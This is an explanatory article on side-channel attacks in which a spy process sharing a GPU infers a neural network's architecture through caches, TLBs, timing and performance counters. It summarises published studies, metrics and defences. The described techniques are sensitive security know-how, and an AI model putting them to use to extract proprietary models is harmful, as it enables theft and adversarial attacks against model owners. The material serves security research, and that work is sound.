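# Inferring Neural Network Architectures from a Process Sharing the Same GPU

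## How GPUs are shared and what the attacker wants to learn

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that does thousands of simple calculations at once. Manufacturers first built GPUs to draw images, but they also suit neural networks, because training or running a network is mostly matrix arithmetic that splits into many small, similar pieces. GPUs are expensive and one program often leaves much of a GPU idle, so operators let several programs share it.

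Suppose that two processes share a GPU and their owners have no reason to trust each other. The victim is the process that trains or runs a neural network. The spy is a process whose owner wants to learn about that network. It can measure only what the system allows, such as how long its own work takes. It cannot read the victim's memory, so it relies on a side channel, an unintended effect of a computation, such as its timing, that reveals information about it. While the victim's network keeps the GPU busy, the spy's work has to wait or its data drops out of a cache, and the pattern of these disturbances differs from one network to another.

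### What an architecture is

A neural network consists of layers, each of which applies one type of operation to the numbers it receives and passes the results on. A convolution layer slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across an image. A fully connected layer computes each of its outputs from all of its inputs. A ReLU layer replaces negative numbers with zero, and a pooling layer shrinks its input by summarising neighbouring values.

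Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, define the architecture as the number and types of layers, the connections between them, and the layers' dimensions, such as the size of a filter or its stride (the step by which it moves). The architecture does not include the weights, which are the numbers the network learns during training. Hu and colleagues use "hyperparameter" only for training settings such as the learning rate, but in much of the side-channel literature it means any setting that the designer fixes before training, including the number of filters in a layer.

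An architecture can be a trade secret, and knowing it also helps an attacker create adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that make a classifier give a wrong answer. An attacker who cannot see inside the target usually builds these inputs on a substitute network, and they work more often the closer the substitute is to the target. Hu and colleagues report that targeted attacks succeeded in 14.6% to 25.5% of cases without knowledge of the architecture and in 75.9% with the architecture they had extracted. *Energon* (2025) also used extracted architecture details and reports an average success rate above 93% for adversarial attacks on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Hu and colleagues tapped the memory and PCIe buses of a device they had physical access to, and *Energon* relies on the GPU's power draw and temperature, so neither result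 came from a spy process that timed its own work or read its own counters. Both are still evidence that an architecture is useful to an attacker, however it is obtained.

An attacker could instead send the network many inputs and compare its outputs with those of candidate networks, but this is slow. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a search for a seven-layer network took 40 GPU-days, even though the researchers already knew the number and types of layers.

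### From layers to kernels

The GPU never receives a "layer". A programmer describes the network in a framework such as PyTorch, and the framework turns the description into a graph of operations. For each operation it calls a library, on NVIDIA hardware usually cuDNN, and the library launches one or more kernels. A kernel is a function that the CPU launches and the GPU executes. (Machine-learning texts also use "kernel" for the filter of a convolution, which is unrelated.)

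The number of kernels per layer varies. Hu and colleagues counted seven implementations of convolution in cuDNN, which chooses among them at runtime, and a single convolution can turn into more than ten kernels. They give a range of 65 to 1,500 kernels for a typical network. So even a spy that could see every kernel start and stop would not immediately know how many layers the network has or where each one begins and ends.

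### The parts of a GPU that matter

A GPU's basic compute unit is the streaming multiprocessor (SM). When a program launches a kernel, it specifies how many thread blocks to run, and the GPU distributes them among its SMs. Within an SM, threads run in groups of 32 that execute the same instruction on different data. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, has 132 SMs (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026, *Behind Bars*).

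Reading from GPU memory is slow, so the GPU keeps recently used data in caches, which are smaller and faster. Each SM has its own first-level (L1) caches. All SMs share one second-level (L2) cache, which on the H100 holds 50 megabytes, compared with 80 gigabytes of memory. When a cache is full, new data pushes old data out. If a program tries to reread data that has been pushed out, the result is a cache miss, which the program can detect because the read takes longer.

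Programs use virtual addresses, which the GPU has to translate into physical locations in memory. It caches recent translations in translation lookaside buffers (TLBs). *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang, 2026) describes three levels of TLBs in NVIDIA GPUs, the third of which serves the whole GPU. TLBs fill up and lose entries just as data caches do.

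A hardware scheduler decides whose work runs. Every program that uses CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general-purpose GPU programs, runs inside a context, which NVIDIA's *Concepts* compares to a process on a CPU. Each context has its own address space, so a spy cannot read the victim's weights directly. Separate address spaces do not isolate the caches, the TLBs or the scheduler, and whether two contexts share these depends on how the operator has set up GPU sharing.

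### Time-slicing

By default, programs take turns on an NVIDIA GPU. NVIDIA's *Architecture* states that work from different contexts cannot execute on the compute engine at the same moment, so the scheduler gives each context a short interval, called a time slice, and then moves on to the next. The change from one program's turn to another's is called a context switch. According to Kim, Lim and colleagues in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, the driver keeps a list of task groups, and the hardware scheduler goes round the list, activating each group in turn and sending its commands to the GPU's engines. On the GPUs they tested, a slice lasts at most about 2 milliseconds.

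During its slice, a program has the compute units to itself. Jin and colleagues point out that a spy cannot measure simultaneous contention, for example for the GPU's internal network, if it and the victim never run at the same time. It can still exploit any component that keeps its contents across a context switch, including caches and TLBs. The spy fills part of a TLB with its own entries during its turn, the victim takes its turn, and the spy then checks which of its entries are gone.

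A spy can also learn from timing. If its kernel spans the victim's turn, the spy gets its result late, and the delay depends on how long the victim held the GPU.

Cloud providers share GPUs between virtual machines in the same way. NVIDIA's vGPU software makes a portion of a GPU look like a whole one to each virtual machine and runs the machines in turn. Jin and colleagues list its three scheduling policies: best effort, the default, in which the machines compete for processing time; equal share among the active machines; and a fixed share for each. In Kubernetes, software that many operators use to run programs across a cluster, an administrator can offer one GPU as several "replicas" that take turns. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* warns that replicas have no memory isolation or fault isolation. Since each context still has its own address space, the warning seems to be about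 a neighbour that uses up the memory or crashes, not one that reads another replica's memory.

### Multi-Process Service

Taking turns wastes capacity when each program is too small to fill the GPU. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several CUDA programs, called clients, run at the same time. Each client keeps an isolated address space, but NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* notes that kernels from different clients may execute on the same SM. An administrator can cap the portion of the GPU's threads that a client may use, but the cap doesn't reserve that portion for the client. According to NVIDIA, clients also share scheduling hardware, memory bandwidth, caches and memory capacity.

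MPS gives a spy more to measure than time-slicing does, because the spy can observe contention as it happens. By default, however, an MPS server accepts clients from only one Linux user at a time, and another user's programs must wait until those clients have finished. An administrator can lift this restriction, but NVIDIA advises doing so only where isolation between users can safely be disregarded. For a spy to run alongside its victim under MPS, either the spy must have access to the victim's account or an administrator must have lifted the restriction. An experiment that runs both programs under MPS assumes one of these conditions.

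### Multi-Instance GPU

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the hardware itself. NVIDIA introduced it in 2020 with the A100, and only some of its data-centre GPUs support it. The 40-gigabyte A100 has eight memory slices of 5 gigabytes and seven slices of SMs, which an administrator combines into up to seven instances. The smallest instance has an eighth of the memory and L2 cache and a seventh of the SMs. Each instance also has its own route to memory, with separate crossbar ports, L2 cache banks, memory controllers and address buses, according to NVIDIA's *MIG User Guide*.

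Programs in different instances run at the same moment and cannot push each other's data out of the L2 cache. Gu and colleagues tested this on an H100 and found no such evictions. MIG does not separate everything, however:

- The third-level TLB serves all instances. Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, worked out the structure of GPU TLBs in order to challenge MIG's isolation, and *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024) reports that programs in different instances slow each other down through it.
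- Memory barriers, which force memory operations to complete in a certain order, have effects across the partitions. Gu and colleagues found that a barrier in one instance delays a particular type of load in another. Launching a kernel triggers such barriers, so a spy can detect when a neighbour launches kernels.
- On the GH200, which joins a CPU and a GPU in one module, hardware counters track how often the GPU uses each page of CPU memory and trigger the transfer of busy pages to GPU memory. All instances draw on the same pool of counters.

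Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, showed the last of these with a simple test. A page moves after 256 accesses. One process accessed its page 254 times, paused while a second process touched its own pages, and then made the last two accesses. Once the second process had touched about 360 to 380 pages, the first one's page tended not to move, because its counter had been reassigned. The result was the same whether or not the two processes ran in separate MIG instances. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security issue, partly because the leakage is coarse.

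MIG also protects programs from each other only when they run in different instances. An administrator can split an instance into smaller compute instances that share its memory and engines, or apply time-slicing inside it. A spy in the same instance as the victim then shares hardware with it in one of the ways described above.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

Most of the studies assume that the spy is an ordinary program with ordinary user rights. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, it runs native code on a machine with all security patches installed, without administrator rights, access to the driver's internals or the victim's cooperation. The attacker in Jin and colleagues' work controls only a rented virtual machine.

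The spy has to run on the same GPU as the victim, and the studies assume that it does. In *Rendered Insecure*, Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2018) treat getting onto the victim's GPU as a separate problem that earlier cloud-security research had investigated. The assumption is a large one, and how much it matters depends on how often strangers share a GPU.

Naghibijouybari and colleagues name three things that a spy can measure: the amount of free GPU memory, the time its own operations take, and performance counters. A performance counter is a hardware register that counts events such as memory reads or cache misses, so that programmers can tune their code. A program can see only the counts for its own kernels, but a spy can still use them to detect a victim's activity, because a victim that uses the cache pushes out the spy's data and so increases the spy's cache misses. The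 group's 2018 attack on a neural network relied on this effect, and NVIDIA later restricted the counters to privileged users.

The attacker can also prepare by running candidate networks next to the spy on a GPU of the same model and recording the measurements each one produces. Kim and colleagues recorded 100 training epochs (passes through the training images) for every candidate. Preparation may require more rights than the attack itself. The GH200 researchers' threat model gives the attacker no superuser rights, but they studied the counters using a modified driver on machines they had rented for the purpose.

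The attacker then trains a classifier, often a long short-term memory network (LSTM), on the recordings and their known labels. An LSTM takes in a series of measurements one step at a time and updates a set of internal numbers at each step, so its output can depend on the order of the measurements as well as their size. Once trained, it assigns a probability to each possible label, either once for a whole recording or at every step.

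### Identifying a known network, reconstructing an unknown one

Researchers use phrases such as "model recovery" for two tasks of very different difficulty.

Model identification means choosing the victim's network from a fixed list. Kim and colleagues used 20 published image classifiers, including VGG-11 and VGG-13, which differ by two layers. The spy records one epoch of the victim's training, the attacker's classifier assigns a probability to each of the 20 networks, and the attacker picks the most probable. Because the designs are public, a correct match reveals every layer of the victim's network. The attacker's classifier has no "none of these" option, so if the victim is training a new design, the result is still one of the 20, at best one that behaves similarly.

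Architecture reconstruction means recovering the layers and their sizes for a network that need not be on any list. For a network that starts like VGG-16, a correct result would begin with a convolution of 64 3-by-3 filters, a ReLU layer, and another convolution of the same size. The standard example is Leaky DNN, an attack by Wei and colleagues. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes it as using the effects of context switches to infer the types and sequence of layers, as well as hyperparameters.

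The two tasks differ greatly in the number of possible answers. An identification attack on Kim and colleagues' list has 20. With the seven layer types that Hu and colleagues use, a plain chain of only five layers has 7⁵, or 16,807, possible sequences, not counting choices of filter size or branching. Many of those sequences make no sense as networks, which helps the attacker, but real networks have far more than five layers. Some attacks fall between the two tasks. For example, Naghibijouybari and colleagues recovered only the number of neurons in the input layer of a small network.

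Neither task yields the weights, so an attacker who has a network's complete architecture still needs data and computing power to train it. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a defence against weight theft, leaves timing attacks over shared links out of its scope because they reveal coarse properties, such as a model's size or architecture, and are much weaker than attacks that recover weights. Knowing the architecture can still help an attacker obtain the weights, since some other extraction methods require it.

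### How researchers score the attacks

For identification, the usual measures are precision, recall and F1. Take one candidate, ResNet-50, and suppose that the victim trains it in 50 of the test runs. The classifier answers "ResNet-50" 48 times, and 45 of those answers are right. Precision is the share of these answers that are right, 45/48 or 93.8%. Recall is the share of the real ResNet-50 runs that the classifier found, 45/50 or 90%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

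F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score here is 91.8%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by labeling every network "ResNet-50", which would give perfect recall but very poor precision. With many candidates, researchers can compute the scores for each one and average them. How impressive a score is depends on the length of the list, because random guessing is right one time in 20 on a list of 20 equally common networks and one time in two on a list of two.

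Reconstruction needs a measure that gives credit for a partly correct sequence. The layer error rate, which Hu and colleagues call the label error rate, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the predicted sequence into the true one, divided by the true number of layers. Suppose the sequences are:

- True: convolution, ReLU, pooling, convolution, fully connected
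- Predicted: convolution, batch normalization, ReLU, pooling, fully connected

Two edits correct the prediction by deleting the batch normalization layer and inserting a convolution before the fully connected layer. The layer error rate is therefore 2/5, or 0.4, although three of the five layers are wrong when compared position by position. The rate is 0 for a perfect prediction and can exceed 1 for a prediction with many extra layers.

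The layer error rate covers only the types of layers and their order. A prediction with every layer type in the right place but every filter size wrong would still have an error rate of 0. Showing that the architecture was recovered therefore also requires a separate figure for the dimensions.

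## What a network's architecture determines about its GPU activity

A network's layer sizes determine most of the work of running it. In an ordinary network, simple formulas give the number of multiplications and the amount of data from these sizes, regardless of the values of the weights and inputs. The formulas therefore put an upper limit on what a spy could infer, even with perfect measurements. Better measurements can't distinguish two architectures that require the same amount of every kind of work.

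### The cost of a convolution

Convolution layers pass data to each other as a stack of grids called channels, and each number in a grid is an activation. A colour image has three channels, and every filter in a layer produces one output channel. For a given layer, k is the width and height of each filter, c is the number of input channels, j is the number of output channels, and h and w are the height and width of the output.

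To compute one output value, the GPU multiplies the k²·c numbers under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the results. One multiplication plus one addition is a multiply-add. The layer has h·w·j output values, and each of its j filters has k²·c weights, so:

multiply-adds = h·w·k²·c·j

weights = k²·c·j

If the stride is 1 and a border of zeros keeps the output as large as the input, the layer reads h·w·c activations and writes h·w·j:

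activations moved = h·w·(c + j)

*Run, Don't Walk* (Chen, Kao and colleagues, 2023) gives the same formulas for layers with the same number of input and output channels. A fully connected layer is the special case in which k, h and w are all 1.

### Equal arithmetic, different memory traffic

Here are two layers with a 56 by 56 output and stride 1:

| | 3×3 filters, 64 to 128 channels | 1×1 filters, 192 to 384 channels |
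|---|---|---|
| Multiply-adds | 231,211,008 | 231,211,008 |
| Weights | 73,728 | 73,728 |
| Activations read | 200,704 | 602,112 |
| Activations written | 401,408 | 1,204,224 |
| Activations moved | 602,112 | 1,806,336 |

Replacing 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters and tripling both channel counts leaves the number of multiply-adds and weights unchanged, because k² falls by a factor of nine and c·j rises by the same factor. The number of activations triples because it depends on c + j. Every layer with filters wider than 1 has a 1×1 equivalent of this kind. An observer can tell the two apart by counting memory reads and writes, but not by counting multiply-adds alone.

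Timing falls in between, because a layer's running time is its work divided by the speed at which the GPU does that work, and the speed depends on the layer's shape. Chen and colleagues ran four stacks of 3×3 convolutions with equal arithmetic on an RTX 2080 Ti and got between 3,010 and 4,893 images per second. *Dissecting FLOPs along input dimensions for GreenAI cost estimations* (2021) also found different times for equal arithmetic on another NVIDIA GPU. Timing therefore reveals something about shape, but very different shapes can run at nearly the same speed. The two slowest stacks were the least alike, one with 96 channels at 56 by 56 and the other with 768 channels at 7 by 7. Their layers differ eightfold in activations and 64-fold in weights, yet their speeds differ by only 5%.

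Li, He and colleagues (2021), in *NeurObfuscator*, measured how much each kind of evidence helps in predicting a network's layers. They used NVIDIA's profiler to record exact traces of 6,000 randomly generated image networks on an RTX 3090, then trained LSTMs to predict the layers from them. With only the duration of each kernel, the layer error rate was between 0.18 and 0.30. Adding reads and writes to main memory reduced it to 0.03–0.04, and adding cache counters reduced it to below 0.005. For the two channel counts of a single convolution, c and j, the average sum of their relative errors was 0.16 with durations alone, 0.04 with memory traffic added, and 0.02 with cache counters added as well. A spy's measurements are much noisier than a profiler's, so these figures are close to a best case for the attacker.

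### What a perfect memory trace leaves open

Hua, Zhang and Suh devised an attack that assumes a complete record of memory accesses, with the address, type and time of each one. Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava, in *Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, describe its steps. When the processor first reads back something that a layer wrote, the next layer has begun. By counting the addresses between two such boundaries, the attacker gets the size of a layer's input, output and filters. The attacker then searches for whole numbers that satisfy three equations,

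input size = (input width)²·c

output size = (output width)²·j

filter size = k²·c·j

and a fourth that links the two widths through the filter width, stride, padding and pooling. Usually several solutions remain, and the attacker trains each one and keeps the most accurate.

Take a layer that turns a 13 by 13 input with 384 channels into 9,216 output values and has 884,736 weights. It could have:

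- 256 filters of 3×3, with pooling down to 6 by 6
- 64 filters of 6×6, with a 12 by 12 output
- 576 filters of 2×2, with pooling down to 4 by 4

If the filter width and the output width both grow by a factor a, and the number of filters shrinks by a², the output size and the number of weights stay the same. The processor writes its results to memory only after pooling, so the trace doesn't show the output size before pooling. A count of multiply-adds would distinguish the 3×3 design, whose filters are applied at 169 positions, from the 6×6 and 2×2 designs, whose filters are applied at 144, but it would not distinguish those two from each other. An attacker would probably guess 3×3 anyway, since designers use it so often.

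In practice, few candidate architectures remain, at least for small networks. Liu and colleagues simulated the attack on four networks of four to eight layers and were left with 4, 6, 1 and 8 possible structures. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) reports full recovery of well-known networks from memory accesses, though on specialised chips that access memory in a more regular pattern than GPUs do.

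### Transformers

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of L blocks that all have the same structure. Its width d is the number of values that represent a token between blocks. Each block has four d by d matrices for attention, the step that combines information from different tokens, and usually two more matrices of d by 4d. That makes 12·d² weights per block. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give these approximations for the number of weights N and the cost of processing one token:

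N ≈ 12·L·d²

operations per token ≈ 2N + 2·L·n·d

Here n is the number of tokens in the context, and a multiply-add counts as two operations. Both formulas leave out the embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers.

A transformer with 32 blocks of width 4,096 and one with 128 blocks of width 2,048 both have 6,442,450,944 weights by this formula, so the 2N term is the same for both. But every block launches roughly the same series of kernels, so the GPU's activity repeats 32 times per pass in the first network and 128 times in the second. Each repetition in the first network also involves four times as many weights, about 201 million compared with 50 million.

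The two networks' total arithmetic isn't exactly equal, because L·d is twice as large for the deeper one. With a context of 1,024 tokens, the second term adds 2.1% to the wide network's arithmetic and 4.2% to the deep one's, so their totals differ by about 2%. At 8,192 tokens they differ by 14%. An observer who had exact totals and knew the context length could use this difference to tell the networks apart. Researchers usually drop the term from their estimates, as *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) notes, and an observer with noisy measurements would do better to count blocks.

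Some details, such as the number of attention heads (the parallel parts into which a block divides its attention calculation), appear in neither formula and so don't affect these totals. Hua, Zhang and Suh's attack ends by training the candidates and keeping the best one. That step would also work poorly here, because models with very different shapes can perform almost equally well. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model with 6 blocks of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss (prediction error) of one with 48 blocks of width 1,600. An attacker who only wants an equally good model therefore loses little by picking the wrong shape.

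### Cache Telepathy

In *Cache Telepathy*, Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas used the link between layer sizes and computation in a working attack. Their victim ran on a CPU, but the same mathematics applies to GPUs because, according to NVIDIA, cuDNN also implements convolutions as forms of matrix multiplication.

To turn a convolution into a matrix multiplication, the software writes each filter as a row of one matrix and each patch of the input that a filter covers as a column of another. This gives:

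- a filter matrix with j rows and k²·c columns
- a patch matrix with k²·c rows and h·w columns
- an output matrix with j rows and h·w columns

An attacker who knows the matrix sizes can use them to infer the architecture. The number of rows in the filter matrix is the number of filters. The number of rows in the patch matrix, divided by the number of filters in the previous layer, is k². If the patch matrix has far fewer columns than the previous layer's output, there was pooling or a stride above 1 in between. Both have the same effect on the sizes, so the attacker cannot tell which was used.

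The spy inferred the matrix sizes from the cache it shared with the victim. CPU libraries multiply large matrices in blocks that fit in the cache, and the block sizes are public or easy to work out. The spy timed its own memory accesses to detect when the victim ran the routines that copy a block, which let it count the blocks. It worked out the remainder from how long the last, smaller blocks took. For two of the three matrix dimensions, the spy could determine only a range when the dimension was no more than twice the block size.

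Yan and colleagues could often resolve such ranges because filter widths are whole numbers. For one layer of ResNet-50, they could only narrow the number of rows in the patch matrix to between 68 and 384. They had measured 118 channels in the previous layer, and the number of rows equals the number of channels times the square of the filter width. A 2×2 filter would require 472 rows, so the filter had to be 1×1.

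The number of candidate architectures fell as follows:

| | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5.4 × 10¹² | 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
| OpenBLAS library, either technique | 16 | 512 |
| Intel MKL library, Flush+Reload | 64 | 6,144 |
| Intel MKL library, Prime+Probe | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

Flush+Reload requires the spy and the victim to share the library's memory pages, which most cloud providers prevent. Prime+Probe needs only a shared cache but is noisier. It did badly on ResNet-50 under MKL because MKL handles small matrices with a different routine that leaves fewer traces.

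The starting figures assume that the attacker already knows the number and types of the layers, that filters are at most 11 wide, and that the number of filters in a layer is a multiple of 64. That leaves 352 options per convolution. The VGG-16 count covers only the network's five distinct kinds of layer, so it is 352⁵, or 5.4 × 10¹². The ResNet-50 count likewise covers only its four distinct modules. A network without such repetition would leave more candidates. Yan and colleagues estimated that training all 16 candidates for VGG-16 would take 32 GPU-days and cost about $2,000.

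### Operator fusion

The formulas treat every layer as a separate step with its own memory traffic, but the software that prepares a network for the GPU often combines several operations into one kernel, which is called operator fusion. Suppose that a ReLU layer follows the 3×3 layer from the first example. Without fusion, the convolution kernel writes 401,408 values, and a second kernel reads them all and writes 401,408 new ones. With fusion, the convolution kernel applies the ReLU before it writes anything, which eliminates the second kernel and its 802,816 reads and writes.

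Batch normalization, which rescales each channel, can disappear completely. After training, the rescaling is constant, so software can build it into the weights of the neighbouring convolution. Chen and colleagues did this wherever they could before measuring speed. A network that originally had batch normalization can then run exactly like one that never did, in which case no side channel could distinguish them.

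Fusion also hides operations that some attacks rely on. Hu and colleagues begin their size estimates with the ReLU layers, where more than 98% of reads miss the cache, so the memory traffic almost equals the size of the data. A fused ReLU has no separate traffic to measure. Li and colleagues trained their predictors to recognise only the larger operations, such as convolutions and pooling, because the small ones are normally fused into them. Other researchers have since attacked compiler-optimized networks specifically. An owner can also deliberately rewrite a network to change its trace.

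### The choice of algorithm

The same layer can cause very different activity depending on how the library computes it. *Low-memory GEMM-based convolution algorithms for deep neural networks* (2017) points out that building the patch matrix in memory copies each activation up to k² times, whereas a 1×1 convolution needs no copying. For the 3×3 layer in the first example, the patch matrix has 1,806,336 entries. If the GPU writes and reads it once, the layer moves about 4.2 million values, more than twice the 1.8 million of its 1×1 counterpart. Without the patch matrix, it would move only a third as many as the counterpart. NVIDIA's *Implicit GEMM Convolution* describes an alternative that avoids the extra traffic by forming small pieces of the matrix as needed. Smaller pieces reuse less data and need more bandwidth, according to NVIDIA's *Tensor Core Performance*.

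The library's choice of algorithm can also change the amount of arithmetic. A common version of the Winograd algorithm computes four outputs of a 3×3 filter with 16 multiplications per channel instead of 36. If the library uses it for the 3×3 layer, the multiplications fall from 231 million to about 103 million, and the twins no longer require the same amount of arithmetic.

An attacker who recognises the convolution algorithm also learns something about the filter size. *Filling the Performance Gap in Convolution Implementations for NVIDIA GPUs*, a survey of cuDNN's performance by Peña, Valero-Lara and Jordà, found Winograd best for most 3×3 convolutions and an implicit matrix multiplication best for 5×5, while only matrix-multiplication methods supported 1×1 filters. The inference isn't certain, because the fastest algorithm also depends on the number of channels and the size of the input.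 When Hu and colleagues classified each kernel by its own measurements, without the context of neighbouring layers, they got about 30% wrong.

### Batch size and input length

Operators often run several inputs together as a batch. A batch of B images multiplies the arithmetic and the activations by B but leaves the number of weights unchanged. Four images of 56 by 56 contain as many positions as one image of 112 by 112, so a convolution layer has the same amount of arithmetic and the same number of activations in both cases. Hu and colleagues' equations divide the measured output by the batch size, so an attacker who has the wrong batch size will get the wrong dimensions. In Cache Telepathy the batch size was visible because the CPU library performed a separate multiplication for each image in a convolution layer, but a GPU library may process the whole batch in one kernel.

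Batch size also affects whether traffic reaches main memory. In 16-bit numbers, the activations of the 1×1 layer take up 3.6 megabytes for one image, which fits in the H100's 50-megabyte L2 cache, but 116 megabytes for a batch of 32, which does not. The 3×3 layer needs 39 megabytes for the same batch, which does fit. So main-memory traffic may hide the 3:1 ratio for one image and exaggerate it for 32. The number format matters too, since 32-bit numbers double the size of the activations. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* lists mixed precision among the sources of noise in side-channel traces.

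For transformers, the length of the text has a similar effect. As long as the context term is small, a network with half the weights does the same total arithmetic on a text twice as long. Lengths also vary between requests, so a spy can infer little about the network from a single total. A series of measurements could reveal more, because each additional token of context adds 2·L·d operations to the processing of the next token. That is 262,144 operations for the 32-block network and 524,288 for the 128-block one. Both increases are tiny compared with the 13 billion operations that either network performs per token, so a spy would have to follow the trend over thousands of tokens.

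## The 2018 experiment with performance counters

A spy program on a real GPU has no exact record of its victim's arithmetic or memory traffic. In 2018, Naghibijouybari and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside, tested whether the spy's own performance counters could substitute for one. They believed this was the first side-channel attack in which one GPU program spied on another through hardware they were both competing for. Earlier researchers had recovered encryption keys from GPUs through timing attacks, but the attacker had to be able to start the encryption program.

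### Why the spy did not target individual cache entries

On a CPU, a spy can often work out which part of a cache the victim used. A cache is divided into many small groups of slots called sets, and data from a given address can go into only one set. If a Prime+Probe spy finds that its data is no longer in a set, the victim has probably used an address that belongs to that set.

Naghibijouybari and colleagues considered such attacks "virtually impossible" on a GPU. The Tesla K40, one of the GPUs they examined, has 12 gigabytes of memory, but its 15 SMs share only 1.5 megabytes of L2 cache. Thousands of threads can be active at once, and the hardware keeps switching between groups of them to avoid waiting for memory. When the spy's data disappears from a cache set, any of those threads could have pushed it out.

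GPUs also hide which way a program branches. The 32 threads of a group execute the same instruction, so if some need the "if" part of a conditional statement and others need the "else" part, the whole group goes through both. On a CPU, the choice of branch can reveal the data that determined it. Losing this information probably matters more to someone stealing an encryption key than to someone inferring an architecture, because a network's layer sizes do not usually depend on such branches.

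In an earlier project, the group had two cooperating programs pass data to each other by causing and measuring fine-grained contention, at more than 4 megabits per second and without errors. The dissertation *Security of Graphics Processing Units (GPUs) in Heterogeneous Systems* summarises that work. The sender helped the receiver by producing a regular pattern to look for. A victim does not help in this way, and the group judged the same measurements too noisy for spying.

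The group was too pessimistic about caches, since Kim and colleagues list later attacks that monitored individual cache sets on GPUs and recovered keystrokes and an encryption key. But an attacker who wants to infer an architecture does not need such detail. Layer sizes determine how much work the GPU does, so even a rough measure of the total work could reveal something about those sizes.

### How a spy's own counters register its neighbour

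The spy can read only the counts for its own kernels, so it repeats the same work. Any change in its counts must therefore have another cause.

Suppose that each spy kernel rereads 10,000 pieces of data that the previous one left in the cache. When the spy has the GPU to itself, its counter shows almost no cache misses. If a victim then loads enough data to push out 3,000 of those pieces, the next spy kernel has about 3,000 misses. The system reports these misses to the spy because they occurred in the spy's own kernel, even though the victim caused them. The spy can't tell from the count which addresses the victim used or which thread used them. If a third program is running, the spy also can't separate the misses it caused from those the victim caused.

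Other counters work in a similar way. When the spy's data is no longer in the cache, the spy has to fetch it from memory, which raises its count of memory reads. The "issue stall" counters record why the spy's instructions had to wait. *Side Channel Attacks on GPUs* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2019), the journal version of the study, states that these counters measure competition for both memory and functional units, the circuits that do the arithmetic.

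### The victim

The victim was a small training program from Rodinia, a collection of programs for testing computer hardware. Rodinia's *Back Propogation* describes the program's two phases. The forward phase calculates each layer's values from the previous layer, ending with the output. The backward phase compares the output with the desired values and passes the error back through the network to adjust the weights. The code comes from an example accompanying a 1997 textbook.

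The LLVM compiler project's adapted copy of the program has 16 neurons in its hidden layer and one output neuron. If the Riverside group used the same values, the smallest network they tested, with 64 input neurons, had 1,040 weights, and the largest, with 65,536, had 1,048,592 (not counting the constants added to each neuron's sum). The first layer is fully connected, so its arithmetic grows in proportion to the number of inputs. The largest network therefore did about a thousand times as much arithmetic as the smallest, and larger differences in work are generally easier for a spy to detect.

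### The measurements

Naghibijouybari and colleagues ran the spy and the victim together under MPS. They used what they had learned about the hardware scheduler to place at least one of the spy's thread blocks on every SM, because some counters only measure activity on their own SM. The spy's threads loaded different hardware at the same time. Some accessed particular sets of the caches, and others used global memory or the functional units.

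The spy launched several hundred short kernels in a row, enough to cover a full run of a victim kernel. At the end of each, it read its counters and stored the values in a list. The group collected these lists over 100 spy kernels, so each recording contains a series of readings for every counter. They made ten recordings for each input size.

They then reduced each series to a few statistics, including its minimum, maximum, average, slope and standard deviation. Two others describe the shape of the distribution. Skew measures how lopsided it is, and kurtosis measures how peaked or flat it is. To choose among all these statistics, the group ranked them by information gain, which is the amount that knowing a statistic reduces the uncertainty about the input size, and kept the best 20. The two papers list these as the top-ranked counters:

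| Counter | What it measures | Useful statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Device memory write transactions | Writes to the GPU's main memory | Skew, standard deviation, mean, kurtosis |
| Memory partition reads | Read requests sent to two parts of main memory | Skew, kurtosis |
| Unified cache throughput | Bytes per second through this cache | Skew, standard deviation |
| Issue stall | Delays in issuing the spy's instructions | Skew, standard deviation |
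| L2 misses | Reads and writes that did not find their data in the L2 cache | Kurtosis |

Only one of the eleven entries in the last column is an average. The others describe how the readings vary within a recording. The skew, for instance, is 4.1 if the victim disturbs 5 of 100 otherwise identical readings by the same amount and 0.4 if it disturbs 40, whatever the size of the disturbance. A larger network keeps the GPU busy for longer and so affects more of the spy's kernels. This suggests that the classifier may have relied partly on how long the victim ran. Neither paper compares the counters with a spy that measured only the victim's running time, so it is unclear how much the counters added.

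Such statistics suit a victim with one unknown size, but they discard most of the information about the order of the readings. An attacker would have to keep the readings in sequence to learn whether a pooling layer came before or after a convolution.

### The scores

The group tried three standard classifiers. Naive Bayes estimates how likely each statistic's value is for each input size and combines the estimates as if the statistics were independent. The nearest-neighbour method finds the three most similar recordings with known input sizes and predicts the most common size among them. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees by vote. The group tested the classifiers with 10-fold cross-validation. They divided the recordings into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part.

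| Classifier | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 80.0% (18.5) | 81.0% (16.1) | 80.0% (21.6) |
| Three nearest neighbours | 86.6% (6.6) | 88.6% (13.1) | 86.3% (7.8) |
| Random forest | 85.5% (9.2) | 87.3% (16.3) | 85.0% (5.3) |

The figures in brackets are standard deviations.

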